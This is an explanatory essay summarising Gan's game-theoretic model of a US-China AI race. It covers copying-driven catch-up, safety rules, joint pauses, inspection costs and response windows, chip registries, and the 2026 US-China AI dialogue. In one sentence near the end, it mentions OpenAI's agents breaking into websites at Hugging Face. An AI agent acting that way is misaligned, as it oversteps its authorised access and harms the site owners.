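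AI Futures Project also argues that American companies could lose their lead through poor security even if they raced. The companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign state, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after they built it. If they slowed capability research while rapidly improving security, their lead might be longer when it mattered most. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but it would need the fourth or fifth to resist a state.

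The United States could also use part of its lead to work on safety, then speed up again if China came close. This is the most practical of the replies, but it depends on good intelligence about Chinese progress, since a Chinese developer might keep its best models for internal use. American politicians would also have to agree that falling behind had become more dangerous than going faster.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds these estimates into a model of two countries. The leader develops AI as in Gan's earlier race model. The follower starts six months behind, and its capability, F_B, advances at the rate

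dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

where F is the leader's capability and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Economists call this copying diffusion. It is fast when the gap is wide and stops when the follower draws level.

Suppose the follower is 100 steps behind and its own research proceeds at a constant speed. To stay six months behind a moving leader, it has to advance 16.7 steps a month. If it would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted, about 13.3 of those 16.7 steps must come from copying and 3.4 from its own research. After the leader halts, the follower closes the first 50 steps in less than four months. Copying slows as the gap shrinks and by then adds only 6.6 steps a month, so the other 50 take about eight months.

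In the full model, where research speeds up over time, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress and δ is 10.6% a month. Nobody has measured either number; Gan infers both from AI Futures Project's estimates, assuming a six-month lead. In the constant-speed version, copying's share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's research. In the full model, this requires using about 0.85% of its compute for research. The common rule in the race model, which cut research to 0.06% of compute, would let the follower overtake after about 13.6 months. A country with an unrestrained rival therefore can't slow down nearly as much as its developers would find worthwhile if they had no foreign competition.

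Better security would give the leader more time. If the follower copied half as fast, it would need 14.9 months to catch up with a leader that had halted. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip export controls might do, would add only 1.3 months. The model leaves out the cost of both policies, so this does not show that security is the better investment.

### Rules that make the leader safer but not the world

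Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe in either country at 80% if both race. The table shows how this changes if only the leader adopts a rule. The middle columns show the case where the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff period, perhaps because that country uses its AI to defend the world against the other's. In the last column, the follower's takeoff period also runs to its end.

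| Rule in the leading country | Chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Chance if the follower also finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month halt, with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month halt, all chips serving customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Minimum shares (25% safety, 5% research) | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 25% safety share, taken from customers | 57% | 16% | 99% |
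| Ban on new models in research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The last two rules lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75%, to 65% under the risk ceiling and 68% under the ban on new models. But both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when its models are most dangerous. The follower keeps going and nearly catches up, so the world has two sets of very dangerous models for months.

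Minimum shares do better because they spread the delay over the whole period. This gives a government with a rival that is racing a reason to prefer them to the risk ceiling. AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the ideal domestic rule. But it accepts that if security is weak, it may be better to spend the extra time at lower levels of capability, where competitors have less to steal.

Whether the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes matters more than the choice of rule. If it does continue, every rule in the table leaves at least an 86% chance of catastrophe, as the last column shows. This is partly because Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If it learned equally fast, a 12-month halt with safety research would leave a 62% chance. If it learned half as fast but also adopted half of the leader's safety findings,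 the chance would be 47%. A leading country therefore has a strong interest in giving away its safety research.

The follower in these simulations never reacts to the leader, so it doesn't slow down when the leader does. AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down in that situation, because it also wants AI development to be safe.

### A pause by both countries

A 12-month halt by both countries is only slightly safer than one by the leader alone, with a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. But a joint halt can last longer, because neither country falls behind the other. The chance drops to 7% with a 24-month joint halt and 2.3% with a 36-month one. Both figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If it does not, a 24-month joint halt still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

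In *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI Futures Project proposes a pause by the United States and China. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown could gain at most about a year if China kept racing, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

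Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan illustrates this with a game in which survival adds 1 to a country's payoff and control over the most advanced AI adds another 4. If both countries pause or both advance, they share control equally. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What a country does | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Payoff after costs |
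|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, like its rival | 90% | 3 | 2.5 |
| Advances alone | 80% | 5 | 3.2 |
| Advances, like its rival | 60% | 3 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while its rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries race and get 1.0.

Inspections can deter cheating if they reveal it early enough for the other country to restart its own programme. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is p, a country that cheats can expect 3.2 − 2.2p. Once p reaches about 32%, that is no better than the 2.5 it would get by keeping the agreement. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from continuing to wait.

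### Why the agreement runs out of time

Detecting a violation helps only if it happens before the cheat gains a decisive advantage, and the time available is called the response window. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch the paused leader, minus any delay in the leader's restart. Halving the window means inspectors must find violations at twice the rate, which Gan assumes costs twice as much. At the baseline cost of inspection, deterring a cheat with a window of w months costs each country about 10.3/w. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 instead of 1.0) and will pay no more than that, so the window must be at least 6.9 months.

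The time a secret programme would need to catch up shrinks during a pause, even if both countries comply. Their models stay the same, but their compute keeps doubling every six months, so a programme that starts later has more chips.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
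| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the payoff with inspections falls below the 1.0 from racing. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and cooperation would hold until month 31.8. The agreement would not collapse then, because the pause in the example lasts 36 months and the leader would be due to restart before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months but would have only 12 at the start, so the agreement would never begin.

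The countries can also extend the agreement by making it more valuable. They could require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and have inspectors verify it. In the simulation, this requirement lowers the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the game, where the chance of catastrophe during a mutual pause falls from 10% to 6.8%. The payoff from keeping the agreement is then 2.6, cheating is less tempting, and cooperation holds until month 25.5.

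A slow response shortens the agreement. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls from month 18.9 to 10.9. Compute that doubles every three months instead of six has the same effect. The model treats this growth as given, but if the agreement also stopped both countries from adding compute, the window would not shrink.

### How far to trust the dates

In Gan's model, the window shrinks because compute grows, but the dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration. Nobody knows how much either government values control over AI or what inspections would cost. The model also leaves out false alarms and renegotiation. Even when cooperation is possible, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, so cooperation still requires each government to expect the other to comply.

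This level of monitoring is also low for a matter of national survival. It removes the expected gain from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would need to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A cautious government might therefore refuse terms that are acceptable in the game.

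Another assumption, that a temporary lead is decisive in itself, does not hold in the simulation. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes the takeoff period first. The follower gains nothing unless it can use its lead, for example to attack the leader's computers.

Gan also assumes the leader's window for cheating stays at 12 months. If growing compute shortened that window too, and a 12-month advance were decisive, the agreement would last only until month 12.4. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in only 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the baseline price.

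The game's 40% risk when both countries race is also half the simulation's 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. After about six months, safety research would have made a race less deadly and the threat credible, but cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

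Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as the baseline allows. The comparison is rough because the game's pause begins at the start of the takeoff period and Plan A's begins near its end. Still, Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or limits on new chips to sustain a pause that long.

### What inspectors would need to see

Under Plan A, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters and would have to publish their research. These measures depend on one another, because even a perfect audit of the declared data centres would miss an undeclared one.

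Counting chips is easier if inspectors can follow them from the factory. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording every change of owner and randomly checking where chips are. It helps that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. An international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would check national rules, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. That gives countries a reason to join, although a weaker one if they can make their own chips.

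AI Futures Project calls chips outside the agreement "dark compute". Even a fairly small hidden site could matter, because a follower that can copy the leader needs little research of its own. In the model, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute.

A government can also defeat checks that would work on a company, by tampering with chips in its own buildings or interfering with equipment before delivery. AI Futures Project therefore thinks a treaty would need stronger hardware checks, such as network taps, than a domestic law would. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips during a pause. Those idle chips would create another danger, because the countries could use them to race extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. To address this, Plan A proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

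Inspections also carry a security risk. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. Inspectors who count chips also learn where the data centres are and how they are protected, which would help an enemy attack them. If developers publish their research, rivals can copy it faster, which shortens the response window. AI Futures Project thinks publishing would harm the United States less if Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway.

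The agreement game includes the money and staff that monitoring requires, but not the secrecy a country loses through inspections. At the start of the pause, each country is 0.64 better off than in a race. If either valued the secrecy it would lose at more than that, it would refuse to sign. Inspection methods that reveal little beyond compliance could therefore matter as much as cheap ones.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

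The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The announcements describe talks on risks and benefits but include no limits on compute and no inspections. They also use different names for the dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called the "AI Dialogue".

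The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would depend on national rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. His example in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. National regulation and international cooperation support each other here, because a government cannot warn a rival about an accident its own companies have concealed.

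In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Shared testing methods could lead both countries to do more safety work without slowing either. They might later help inspectors agree on what counts as a forbidden advance, but neither government has promised to show the other its unreleased models.

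Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that he said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In the model, such restrictions lengthen the response window by slowing the follower's research. They also give China less reason to trust American intentions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think new chip curbs could strain the improvement in relations.

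At a regional summit in Shenzhen on the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and would not allow it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. That appears to rule out an international inspectorate for now, though not necessarily a bilateral deal. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. He argued that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

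According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet next in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
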